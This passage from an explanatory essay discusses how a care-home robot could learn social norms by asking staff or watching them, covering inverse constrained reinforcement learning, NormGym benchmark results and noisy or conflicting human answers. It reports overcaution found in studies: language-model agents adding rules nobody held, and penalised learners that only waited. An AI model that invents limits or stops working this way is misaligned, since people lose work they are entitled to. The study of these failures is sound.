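All four models made societies look too similar, with estimates that had less than half the spread across societies found in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper, and vacuuming a corridor is presumably closer to the ordinary kind.

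When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, the models' answers most resembled their own estimates for the United States and a few other English-speaking countries, though the answers were not especially close to what Americans in the survey had said. A robot whose prompt doesn't mention where it works may therefore start from a rough picture of American norms. Prompting in the local language helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

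Underestimating these differences can make an agent slow to learn from local people. Suppose the robot's first guess for a society is the worldwide average rating. Individual ratings within a society vary with standard deviation σ, and the averages of different societies vary with standard deviation τ. Under the usual assumption that both follow a normal distribution, the first guess deserves as much weight as

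σ² / τ²

local judgements. If σ is 1.5 points and τ is 0.5, that is nine judgements, so after nine local answers the robot's estimate should lie halfway between the worldwide average and the local one. If the robot instead takes τ from the language model's estimates and gets 0.25, its first guess counts as 36 judgements. The same nine answers then move it only a fifth of the way, and it needs 36 to get halfway. Designers can avoid this by taking τ from survey data, which requires no further questions in the care home.

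## What can an agent learn by watching instead of asking?

Watching takes up nobody's time, and a care-home robot will see far more behaviour in a week than it could ever ask about. But the behaviour is unlabelled, so the robot has to guess what people would have done if no norm had stopped them. An agent that learns by watching therefore learns permissions much faster than prohibitions, unless people visibly give something up to follow a norm or someone reacts to a breach.

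### Why an act may be missing

Suppose the robot has watched the human cleaner for a month and has never seen her vacuum the corridor in the rest hour after lunch. Several explanations would fit that record equally well. The home may forbid it, she may take her break then, or she may see no point in vacuuming a floor she did at eleven. She may also vacuum at that hour only after a spill, and nobody has spilled anything yet.

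How much the record proves depends on how often she would vacuum in the rest hour if she were free to. Call that share p. If the act is allowed, the probability that it is missing from n independent occasions is

(1 − p)^n.

With p = 2%, this probability first falls below 5% at n = 149 (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049). At one rest hour a day, the agent would have to watch for about five months, whereas one reliable answer from a nurse would settle the same point. The number of occasions needed grows as 1/p, just as the number of random labelled cases grows as 1/ε.

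| How often people would do the act if allowed | Occasions without it before the probability falls below 5% | Time needed at one occasion a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 days |
| 10% | 29 | 1 month |
| 2% | 149 | 5 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 years |

Even an unreliable answer can provide as much evidence as many days of watching. If the cleaner never breaks a norm, each day that the rest hour passes without vacuuming multiplies the odds that vacuuming is prohibited then by 1/0.98, or about 1.02. An answer that is right 80% of the time multiplies them by 4, about as much as 69 such days.

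These figures make watching look more effective than it is, because they assume that the robot knows p. If the cleaner is always on her break in the rest hour, p is zero and watching for more days will not help. The figures also assume that the occasions are independent, but a cleaner who follows a rota may have made one decision when she drew it up and then repeated it 149 times.

Permissions are easier to learn than prohibitions. Suppose the cleaner would vacuum during the rest hour on 2% of days if it were permitted, but on only 0.1% if it were prohibited. Seeing her do it once favours permission by 20 to 1, which roughly cancels the evidence for prohibition from the 149 days without vacuuming. If staff walk past her and nobody objects, the evidence for permission is stronger.

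### Prohibitions that cost something to obey

An agent learns more from what a person doesn't do when the person had a good reason to do it. Suppose the cleaner often fetches sheets from the linen room. Going by the corridor would take her two minutes, but she always goes through the kitchen, which takes four. A norm against using the corridor would explain why she takes the longer route.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning builds on this idea. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. The inverse problem starts with demonstrations by experts and looks for the constraints that explain why they passed up reward. It assumes that the experts solve

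maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε.

Here r is the reward for taking action a in situation s at step t, c is the cost of that action under the constraint, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The budget ε is zero for an absolute prohibition, such as never blocking the fire door, and positive for something people tolerate in small amounts, such as noise. The learner knows r and has to find c.

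*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure as a series of rounds. In the care home, the robot would first plan the quickest route, which runs along the corridor. The cleaner's recorded trips never go that way, so the robot marks the corridor as forbidden and plans again. It repeats this until its route matches hers.

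Many of these methods also allow for experts who don't always take the best route. They assume that an expert takes an allowed route with probability proportional to exp(β × reward) and never takes a forbidden one. The table applies this to three routes, with β = 1 and a loss of one point of reward per minute.

| Route to the linen room | Minutes | Share of trips if all routes are allowed | Share of trips if the corridor is forbidden |
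|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2 | 88% | 0% |
| Kitchen | 4 | 12% | 98% |
| Garden | 8 | 0.2% | 2% |

If the corridor were open, there would be only a 1.4% chance of the cleaner choosing the kitchen twice in a row, so two trips are enough to suggest that something keeps her out of the corridor. The robot would have to see 166 trips that don't go through the garden to conclude that it is forbidden too, because she would rarely go that way even if it were allowed.

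Inverse methods usually look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the experts' behaviour. This usually leaves out the garden, because experts would avoid a slow route even if it were allowed. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) tested this kind of learning in four small grid worlds with forbidden squares. In two of them, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some forbidden squares had no effect on the expert's best route.

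That does no harm if the robot only ever fetches linen. If it later has to water the garden, it will not have learned that residents object to machines there. The agent learns the prohibitions that affected the people it watched, which may not be the ones that affect its own work.

### Several norms fit the same behaviour

Learning constraints from demonstrations depends heavily on the assumption that the learner knows the reward. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so most methods fix the reward to make the problem solvable. The cleaner, for example, may go through the kitchen because she likes talking to the cook. A robot that assumes she cares only about saving time would mistake her preference for a prohibition on the quicker route. If the robot could assume any reward, it could explain every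 prohibition as a preference.

Records of movement alone don't reveal the difference between a norm and a widespread preference. Designers can sometimes write down a person's reward with fair confidence, for example when a driver wants to reach the end of a motorway quickly. It would be much harder for a cleaner who also cares about her back, her friends and her tea break.

Even with the correct reward, several norms can fit the same behaviour. Suppose the corridor has three stretches, and the shortcut to the linen room crosses all of them. A ban on one or more stretches rules out the shortcut, so seven different sets of forbidden stretches predict exactly the same trips. Watching more trips to the linen room won't show which set is right, but asking about each of the three stretches will.

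Yue and colleagues therefore define the set of all costs that would make the expert's behaviour optimal, instead of trying to identify a single constraint, and ask how accurately a learner can recover that set. For an absolute prohibition, any positive cost fits the behaviour equally well, so the behaviour can show that the corridor is out of bounds without showing how strongly people feel about it. The robot needs that information when two norms conflict.

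An agent can also infer a false norm when two options are equally good. In their informal account, Yue and colleagues treat an unused route as forbidden if it is just as good as the expert's. By that reasoning, a nurse who always takes the left-hand staircase out of habit would seem to be obeying a ban on the right-hand one. Their formal definition avoids this mistake by assigning a constraint only where the unused action would have brought more reward.

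### How many demonstrations are enough?

Yue and colleagues also prove how much experience a learner needs. Apart from logarithmic factors, one of their methods recovers the set of possible constraints to within an error ε (here an accuracy, not the budget) from at most about

σ² S A / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

samples, where S is the number of situations and A the number of actions. Doubling the number of situations doubles the bound, and halving the error quadruples it. A binary search over start times needs only one more question to halve the error.

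The factor σ grows as the smallest difference in reward between two actions shrinks. If that difference halves, the bound can rise almost fourfold. This agrees with the linen-room example, where the robot quickly learned about the route that would have saved the cleaner time.

To collect samples, the learner moves around the environment itself and, in every situation it reaches, sees which action the expert would take. Someone has to supply those actions, however, so each sample takes about as much human effort as answering a question. A second method needs fewer samples because it explores only behaviour that might still turn out to be best. It learned fastest of the six exploration strategies in the grid worlds, for much the same reason that Regan and Boutilier's agent asked fewer questions by ignoring rewards that couldn't change its decision.

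A more practical problem for an agent with a fixed set of recordings is telling whether it has enough. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the designer chooses a confidence level, and the method returns a constraint that should be at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

To do this, the method estimates the share of people who would judge a given behaviour safe, and uses a cautious lower limit instead of the average. Suppose the recordings amount to n cases in which such behaviour was safe and none in which it wasn't. Under the type of distribution the method uses, the lower limit at confidence λ is

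(1 − λ)^(1/(n + 1)).

At 90% confidence, the limit is 56% after 3 cases, 81% after 10 and 93% after 30. The actual method uses a neural network to estimate how much each recording should count towards n for a given behaviour.

The robot's constraint is therefore strict when it has few recordings, and loosens as it gets more. To check whether it has enough, the robot works out the best behaviour its current constraint allows. If that behaviour achieves too little, the robot needs more recordings or its designers must accept less confidence.

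Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two simulated driving tasks. They set the confidence at 70%, so they expected violations in fewer than 30% of runs, and found this for four of the five robots. They then raised the confidence to 80% for one simulated walking robot and compared 100, 200 and 300 recordings. Violations eventually fell below 20% in all three cases, so 100 recordings were enough. But with fewer recordings, the robot was more cautious than it needed to be and earned less reward.

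The recordings for the simulated robots came from a program that knew the true constraints, and the researchers kept only runs without a violation. This made the recordings unusually clean, whereas people at work are less consistent.

The driving tasks used recordings of real drivers and concerned either speed or the distance between vehicles. If the limit is a single number, seven chosen questions would locate it to within 1% of its range. But few drivers could say how many metres they leave at a given speed, and Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that the right distance also depends on the weather and the traffic. People can show this standard more accurately than they can state it, which is a good reason to watch them.

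### Watching with a list of possible norms

An agent can learn much faster if it starts with explicit candidate norms. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) placed a learner in a simulated world where agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly when the river is dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including one that banned taking apples from someone else's territory and one that required cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% polluted.

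The learner started with 68 possible norms and gave each a low initial probability. After every action it observed, it used Bayes' rule to update each norm's probability, based on how likely the action would be if that norm held.

To find that probability, the learner worked out what a self-interested agent would do if it followed the norm. An agent that leaves ripe apples on someone else's land gives up reward, so the learner's belief in the ban rises. This applies the reasoning from the linen-room example to a written list. The world contained no sanctions.

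The Bayesian learner acquired most of the five norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that other researchers' "model-free" agents needed. Such agents adjust their behaviour to the rewards they receive and have no explicit model of the world or its rules. Nobody ran the two kinds of learner on the same task, and the contrast shows the value of prior knowledge more than of watching, because the Bayesian learner already had a list that included the true norms and could predict how the agents it watched would behave under each one.

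The learner also came to believe in many norms that didn't exist. After 300 steps, it had found on average 83% of the five real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real, or about four of thirteen. That share fell with longer watching. It had been 47% after 75 steps, although the learner had found only a quarter of the real norms by then.

Some of the false norms were about situations that never arose. For example, the learner concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, but the river never got that dirty because the cleaners did their job. Other false norms overlapped with real ones, because the learner assessed each candidate separately and didn't notice that one already explained what it had seen.

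The learner also missed a real norm that was hard to follow. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but they often failed to catch the cleaner. After 300 steps, the learner's average belief in this duty was only 0.4. A nurse could have told it in one sentence that the duty existed and that people often failed to fulfil it.

If any combination of the 68 norms might be in force, the learner would need up to 68 yes/no questions to check them all. After watching, it could ask only about the thirteen or so it believed were in force. The answers would remove false norms from its list but wouldn't recover a real norm missing from it.

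Norms for particular roles take longer to learn because fewer people demonstrate them. In a further experiment, agents "died" and newcomers replaced them. A ban that applied to everyone survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties tied to one role died out even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a newcomer had only one other agent in its role to learn from. The agents also kept changing which norms they followed, making duties that took many steps especially hard to pass on. When only one person holds a role, such as a lone night nurse, a robot would learn the duties better by asking that person than by watching.

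Watching other learners is riskier still. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agent, the learners converged on a set of shared norms, many of which had no function. Robots learning from one another in the same home could likewise end up obeying a rule that no person ever held.

### Fifty arbitrary norms in *NormGym*

Li and colleagues designed *NormGym* so that language-model agents couldn't work out the local norm from general knowledge. A newcomer that doesn't know the norm enters a simulated café with five to nine other agents. It has errands to run, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. An agent that breaks the norm gets a red X, visible to everyone, for one step.

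The 50 norms come in four families:

- Access norms (12) restrict where agents may go, for example by forbidding the left door.
- Procedure norms (11) restrict how or when they may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms (16) prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation norms (11) share out seats, doors or space, sometimes by the colour of an agent's shirt.

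The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At every step it may rewrite a short statement of what it believes the norm is. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see sanctions. The newcomer then uses its final statement in three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a bank or a library. It succeeds in an episode only if it completes both errands without a violation. The table gives the success rates in the café for each family, and the overall rates in both settings.

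| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Better of two reinforcement learners | 44.4% | 0% | 0% | 9.1% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
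| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

After 200 steps of watching and trying, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded less than half as often in the café as it did when told the norm in a single sentence. It had usually broken the norm itself during those steps as well. Four smaller open models did far worse, with success rates between 0% and 3.3%.

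The human figure shows that people can solve the task, not how well an average person does. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, and Li and colleagues report the best of about four attempts at each norm.

The reinforcement learners trained for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they completed between 98% and 100% of their goals in the café but mostly ignored the norm. With penalties, they waited on more than half of all steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they only waited. They seem to have learned that moving was dangerous without learning which moves were forbidden. An agent that learns from its own sanctions may stop being useful before it learns to comply, and in a care home, residents would have to put up with the violations it committed while learning.

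### What the models learned from others

Li and colleagues also tracked how the written beliefs changed. The stronger models improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then made little progress, even though they kept breaking the norm and seeing sanctions. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

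In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed at step 40 that nobody may move within six squares of an agent from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves and nobody penalised them. In a world where every breach brings a red X, one unpunished move is enough to refute the belief. The model gave up the belief only when it was penalised for a move of its own.

Small changes after compliant acts are sometimes right, because one more day without a forbidden act is weak evidence of a prohibition, as the rest-hour example shows. But a compliant act is strong evidence against any prohibition that would have ruled it out, and the model didn't use that evidence either.

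The design may explain part of the difference between the models' own violations and those of others. Sanctions against other agents appeared as marks in the picture, while sanctions against the newcomer were also described in words, both in the prompt and in its memory of recent steps. The models may have missed the sanctions against others, rather than seen them and failed to draw the conclusion. The belief ratings are also somewhat uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol produced them, including the ratings of its own beliefs. Human raters agreed with about 70% of the ratings they checked.

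Like the learner in the apple world, the models inferred too many norms. In Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% of the separate rules had no basis in the true norm or the task. In one run, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. Following such rules doesn't offend anyone, but it slows the agent down, and an agent that never breaks them won't discover that they are false.

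The models were better at ignoring habits. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms where it had succeeded every time, but gave all the other agents a harmless shared habit, such as pausing after each move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. This result is more encouraging than that of Wynn and colleagues, where newcomers copied their group's verbal tics, though it covers only norms the model had already mastered.

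Real communities would be harder to learn from in some respects, because the norms in *NormGym* never change and the sanctions are immediate, public and always correct. In a care home, a resident may say nothing until the evening and then complain to the manager.

### Combining watching with asking

To find out which sound sequences a language allows, linguists have long collected words that people use and asked speakers whether invented words sound possible. Neither "blick" nor "bnick" is an English word, but most English speakers find "blick" more acceptable. A learner would have to generalise from existing words or ask a speaker to discover this difference.

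In *Learning Phonotactics from Linguistic Informants*, Breiss, Ross and colleagues (2024) had a program learn which sound patterns a language forbids, either from words drawn at random from the language or from yes/no judgements on strings it chose itself. They tested it on one language modelled on vowel patterns found in many real languages, and on others that were computer-generated. When the program chose its questions by information gain or a similar measure, it needed about as many examples as when it learned from existing words, and sometimes fewer.

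Asking therefore had a smaller advantage here than in the corridor. One reason may be that a single acceptable word shows that all the sound patterns in it are allowed. A word from the list and a judgement from a speaker also each count as one example in this comparison. If the words are already available but each judgement takes up a speaker's time, watching is the better choice when both methods need the same number of examples.

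Breiss and colleagues also describe learners that choose at every step between seeing the next word from the list and asking a question. One version estimates how much information the next word and its best question would each provide, then picks the more informative option. Another bases its choice on how informative each source has been so far. A robot using this approach would also have to consider how much of people's time its questions take. It could keep watching while it works and ask only when a question is worth that time.

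In robotics, demonstrations can give a learner behaviour that people are able to judge. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) describes training a robot to move among people without making them uncomfortable. An untrained robot moves almost at random, which gives people little basis for preferring one movement to another. The researchers therefore had experts steer the robot first, then had it explore on its own by seeking out unfamiliar situations. After that, people compared pairs of short movements and picked the better one. The robot chose the pairs for which it was least sure what people would prefer.

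The demonstrations served as examples of good behaviour in these comparisons, but the robot didn't assume they were good. People judged them along with everything else, so a clumsy demonstration could lose a comparison. This avoids two weaknesses that Wang and colleagues describe. Demonstrations are noisy, and they seldom include failures, so a robot may learn from them what is comfortable but not what is dangerous.

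Wang and colleagues tested the robot in simulation and with ten people. The baselines were a conventional navigation program and learners with hand-written rewards. None of them learned from demonstrations alone, so the study can't show how many demonstrations one comparison replaces.

The robot in the corridor can combine watching and asking more simply. Suppose the evening quiet time could begin at any minute of the day, so that the robot needs 11 yes-or-no questions to find the start. If it has seen the cleaner vacuum at 7:45 p.m. without any objection, and assumes this was allowed, the quiet time must begin later. That leaves 254 possible minutes, which the robot can narrow to one with eight questions. Watching saves only three questions because each question already halves the number of candidates.

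### When watching is the better choice

Watching helps far more with the one forbidden door among sixty, which could take 59 questions to find. The cleaner already knows which door it is. Suppose she has at least a 50% chance of vacuuming outside each permitted door on any given morning, regardless of what she did on other mornings. Over ten mornings, the chance that she never vacuums outside a particular permitted door is at most 1 in 1,024, and the chance that this happens to any of the 59 is below 6%. The robot will then probably have one door left, and it can ask one question to confirm that the door is forbidden and not just stuck.

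This works because the cleaner's ordinary work shows the robot every permitted case many times without it having to ask. It would fail for rare situations, such as an ambulance crew with a stretcher, which the robot still has to ask about.

An agent can learn much more from watching if it sees people sanctioned for breaking norms. If a robot sees a nurse scold a colleague for vacuuming during the rest hour, it learns about as much as it would from asking and being told "no", without taking up anyone's time. It still has to work out what the scolding was for, since the colleague may also have left a cable across the doorway.

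But sanctions are rare where people follow the norms well. If staff break a norm on one occasion in 200 and someone reacts half the time, the robot will see one reaction every 400 occasions on average. *NormGym* avoids this by always including an agent that ignores the norm. New employees play a similar role in a care home. For a few weeks, they make mistakes that experienced staff no longer make, and colleagues correct them aloud, often explaining why. A robot that follows a trainee around could learn more in those weeks than in a year of watching experienced staff.

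## What happens when answers are unreliable or people disagree?

A colleague who corrects a trainee may have the rule wrong, and the nurse on the next shift may disagree with both of them. Most of the counts so far assume that answers are correct and that staff agree. If one answer in ten is wrong, the robot has to ask about twice as many questions. If staff disagree, it also has to ask more people.

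### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose a nurse gives the wrong answer one time in ten, at random, and the robot needs ten yes/no questions to find a norm. If it treats every answer as correct, its chance of finding the right norm is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A single wrong answer can also cause a large error. If she wrongly says "no" to vacuuming at noon and answers everything else correctly, a binary search will place the start of the evening quiet time at noon.

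A robot can recover from a mistaken answer if it lowers a norm's probability after each conflicting answer instead of eliminating the norm, but it then needs to ask more questions.

An answer that is wrong with probability p conveys at most 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If each answer has a p = 10% chance of being wrong, the binary entropy H(p) is 0.47, so each answer conveys about 0.53 bits. A norm that takes ten questions to learn from reliable answers therefore takes at least 10/0.53, or about 19.

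| Share of wrong answers | Most bits per answer | Approximate minimum for a norm that took 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

These minimums apply when the robot must be almost certain. The bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) implies that accepting a 5% risk of naming the wrong norm lowers them by only about 5%. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) reports that good search methods come close to the minimum when there are very many candidates.

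With fewer candidates, becoming confident takes a larger share of the questions. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, prove a bound for questions like "Does the quiet time begin at eight, earlier or later?" With 1,024 equally likely start times and one wrong answer in ten, about 29 such questions are enough on average for 95% confidence. If the robot instead repeated each of the ten original questions and took the majority answer, it would have to ask each one seven times, or 70 questions in all, because asking each one five times gives only 92% confidence.

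Errors also complicate the final check, because even a perfect rule would conflict with about 30 of the nurse's verdicts on 299 random cases. The robot would have to ask about those cases again, which works only if she doesn't make the same mistake twice.

### Mistakes that repeat

Suppose the rest hour used to end at two and now ends at three, but one nurse missed the announcement. She will approve vacuuming at half past two no matter how often the robot asks. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) calls this kind of error persistent. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) explains that repeating a question removes errors only if each answer has an independent chance of being right.

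Asking different people helps if their mistakes are unrelated. If three nurses each independently have a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But if the whole shift relies on the same out-of-date notice, asking a third nurse is no more useful than asking the first nurse a third time.

*Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) proposes filtering out labels that look wrong and asking about similar cases instead of repeating the question. This could help if the nurse misread one situation. It wouldn't help if she were mistaken about the rest hour, because she would get a question about a quarter past two wrong for the same reason.

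### Simulated people who break the assumptions

Wrong answers can do more harm when the agent uses them to choose its next question. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tests whether questions chosen by the agent still work better than random ones when people are inconsistent or the agent has the wrong hypothesis class.

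Most of Keswani and colleagues' simulated respondents compared pairs of options using a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features, with each weight drawn at random between −1 and 1. Each respondent answered up to 50 comparisons. One active learner selected the pair closest to its current boundary between "A is better" and "B is better". A second active learner, which was Bayesian, selected the pair with the highest information gain. A third learner selected pairs at random. All three fitted the same kind of linear model to the answers, so they differed only in how they selected pairs. The researchers measured how often each model correctly predicted the respondent's choice on 1,000 new comparisons, averaged over 50 respondents.

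In the first set of tests, respondents changed their weights once, partway through. Some began to use only one feature, some went from using one feature to using all of them, and some switched to an unrelated set of weights. In the second set, respondents didn't fit the linear model because they used a short series of if–then rules, gave one feature more weight depending on another, or relied on features the learner couldn't see.

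The last tests covered two kinds of noise. With response noise, a respondent has fixed weights but sometimes picks the worse option, mostly when the two options are close. With preference noise, the weights vary from one question to the next.

| What goes wrong | Chosen questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Weights change, 5 features | The Bayesian learner often pulls ahead again within 10 to 20 comparisons |
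| Weights change after 20 or 30 comparisons, 10 features | Both active learners are often no better, or worse, up to the 50th comparison |
| Respondent uses if–then rules | With few features, both are about equal or worse; with many, the Bayesian learner is slightly better after 30 comparisons |
| Features affect each other's weight | Both can be better if this is rare |
| Respondent uses hidden features | The advantage shrinks as more features are hidden |
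| Response noise | The Bayesian learner is better even with a lot of noise, the other only with a little |
| Preference noise | Neither is better at almost any level of noise |

Before the weights changed, both active learners were always more accurate than the random one. They could fall behind afterwards because they chose questions based on earlier answers that no longer held. Suppose the robot has estimated a nurse's weight on quiet at about 0.7. Then a resident slips on spilled food, and the nurse's weight on quiet drops to 0.3. The robot keeps asking her to choose between plans that would distinguish a weight of 0.68 from one of 0.72, and she picks the cleaner plan each time. Her answers show that the weight is below 0.7 but not how far below. Random questions would include some about the rest of the range.

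A wrong hypothesis class causes a similar problem. The learner asks the questions that best separate the rules it considers possible, and the answers may reveal little about the rule the person really uses. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) finds that this bias depends on how far the model is from the truth, and that it is smaller in models that assume more variation in the answers. A designer who is unsure of the hypothesis class should therefore have the learner assume that people's answers are noisier than they seem.

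Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight, or ignoring the first few. Both require knowing roughly when people are likely to change their minds. They also expect the active learners to recover eventually, but a robot that chooses its questions to save staff time can't wait for hundreds of answers. These results all come from simulations, which show what could go wrong but not how often real people behave this way.

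### How often people change their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons in two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, three with an obvious answer and three meant to divide people.

In the larger of the two studies, the 52 people who gave enough answers were over 99% consistent on the obvious comparisons. On the divisive ones, they went against their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Only five people gave the same answer every time on each of the six comparisons. If someone's usual choice is right and they depart from it at random 14% of the time, each answer conveys about 0.42 bits, and a norm that would take ten questions with reliable answers takes at least 24.

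Rushing doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On one divisive comparison, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. Answers were least stable when a person's other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims, as the logistic choice model predicts.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. The predictions of two models of the same person matched on an average of 79.6% of all possible comparisons, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. This small difference is not a fair measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the same-person models were each fitted to a single session. They therefore contained more estimation error than the models used to compare different people, which were fitted to all of each person's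 sessions. Even for simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the predictions of models fitted to separate sessions matched only 88.6% of the time.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), supports the main finding. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar range, 8% to 20%, for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

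In the 2025 study, personal models' error rate on comparisons was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their repeated answers and their overall pattern of choices than for people who were stable in both. For the unstable group, models trained on three of the four sessions tested became less accurate as more questions passed.

When someone changes an answer, the right response depends on the reason. A robot should rely on a nurse's latest answers if she has thought about vacuuming more carefully, but average over all of them if she was tired. Some participants in the 2025 study came to rely on fewer features, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered or that they wanted to finish. It's impossible to tell which from their choices alone, so a robot that notices a changed answer should ask for the reason.

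The participants were lay people making decisions about kidneys for strangers, and clear norms may produce much steadier answers. They were almost perfectly consistent on obvious comparisons, which suggests that a nurse will always give the same answer about blocking a stretcher, though her answer about vacuuming at 8:45 may vary.

### Order and wording

Both groups shuffled the positions of the patients and their features between repeats so that people wouldn't recognise a question. Some of the changed answers may therefore be reactions to the layout, and the researchers can't distinguish these from changes of mind. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people's judgements about who should get a kidney varied with the kind and source of feedback they received, so a robot that tells people most of their colleagues disagree may alter the answers it is trying to collect.

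Order effects are harder to detect when the robot uses active learning, choosing each question based on earlier answers. For example, nurses might become stricter about noise after hearing a question about a dying resident. If every nurse gets the questions in random order, this effect spreads evenly over the other questions. With active learning, nurses who answer differently also get different orders, so the robot may mistake the effect of the order for a difference of opinion.

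The robot can test for wording effects by asking the same question in opposite ways. Suppose 70% of staff say "yes" to "May I vacuum now?", while 40% of a similar group say "yes" to "Should I wait?" Approval is then 70% by the first wording and 60% by the second. Some people may be saying "yes" to whatever the robot asks. Using each wording half the time would reduce that bias.

### Asking enough people

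Even if everyone answers perfectly, one nurse's verdict doesn't establish a group's norm. If a share a of the group approves of an act, a random sample of n people fixes that share, with 95% confidence, to within about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

For a = 50% and n = 100, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 400 people, and 3 points takes over 1,000. In a care home with 30 staff, the robot could ask all of them and have no sampling error, but it would still have left out the residents.

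The robot needs to ask far fewer people if it only has to learn what most people think and they largely agree. When 90% hold the same view, the majority among five randomly chosen people matches that view 99% of the time. When 55% hold it, the robot needs to ask about 270 people to be right 95% of the time. Ten questions would take 50 judgements in the first case and about 2,700 in the second.

Collecting more judgements from the same few people can't replace a wider sample. Ten nurses who answer 100 questions each provide 1,000 judgements, but the robot has only ten opinions on any one question. It can ask different people about different cases, as long as each case gets enough answers. The MannersDB collection has 11,050 sets of ratings for 750 simulated home scenes, according to *GRACE* (2024), or about 15 per scene. Each set scores eight robot actions from 1 to 5. *Mind Your Manners!*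 (2020) used these ratings to show that people find vacuuming inappropriate when the robot is very close to them. But ratings from 15 people can estimate the approval rate in a single scene only to within about 25 percentage points.

Hierarchical models, like the one Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used for simulated societies, make better use of a few answers from each person. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied one to the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The model also learns which weights tend to occur together, for example that someone who gives infants a high weight probably gives pregnant women a high weight too.

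The model learned from eight judgements per person and then predicted that person's next five. Each person's eight answers left a lot of uncertainty about the 18 weights the model had to estimate. Its predictions improved as the number of respondents rose from 4 to 128. Separate models for each person did not improve, because they couldn't use one person's answers to learn about another.

In a care home, such a model's estimate for a new nurse would lie between her own answers and the staff average. But if the staff are split into two camps, the model pulls each person's estimate towards a middle position that nobody holds.

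### Combining answers that conflict

When answers conflict, the robot still has to decide whether to vacuum. Following the majority gives the same rule to a home where 51% approve and one where 99% do, and it ignores how strongly people disagree. In a close vote, the answers may not show which side is larger. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' comparisons, 52.9% of all answers favoured the same patient, but with 52 participants, the margin of error was roughly ten points. Individuals also changed their answers about one time in seven.

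Some datasets omit disputed cases. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) had four people judge whether each robot action was appropriate, and excluded actions without sufficient agreement. This makes the labels more reliable, but a robot trained only on such labels would have no examples of cases that divide people.

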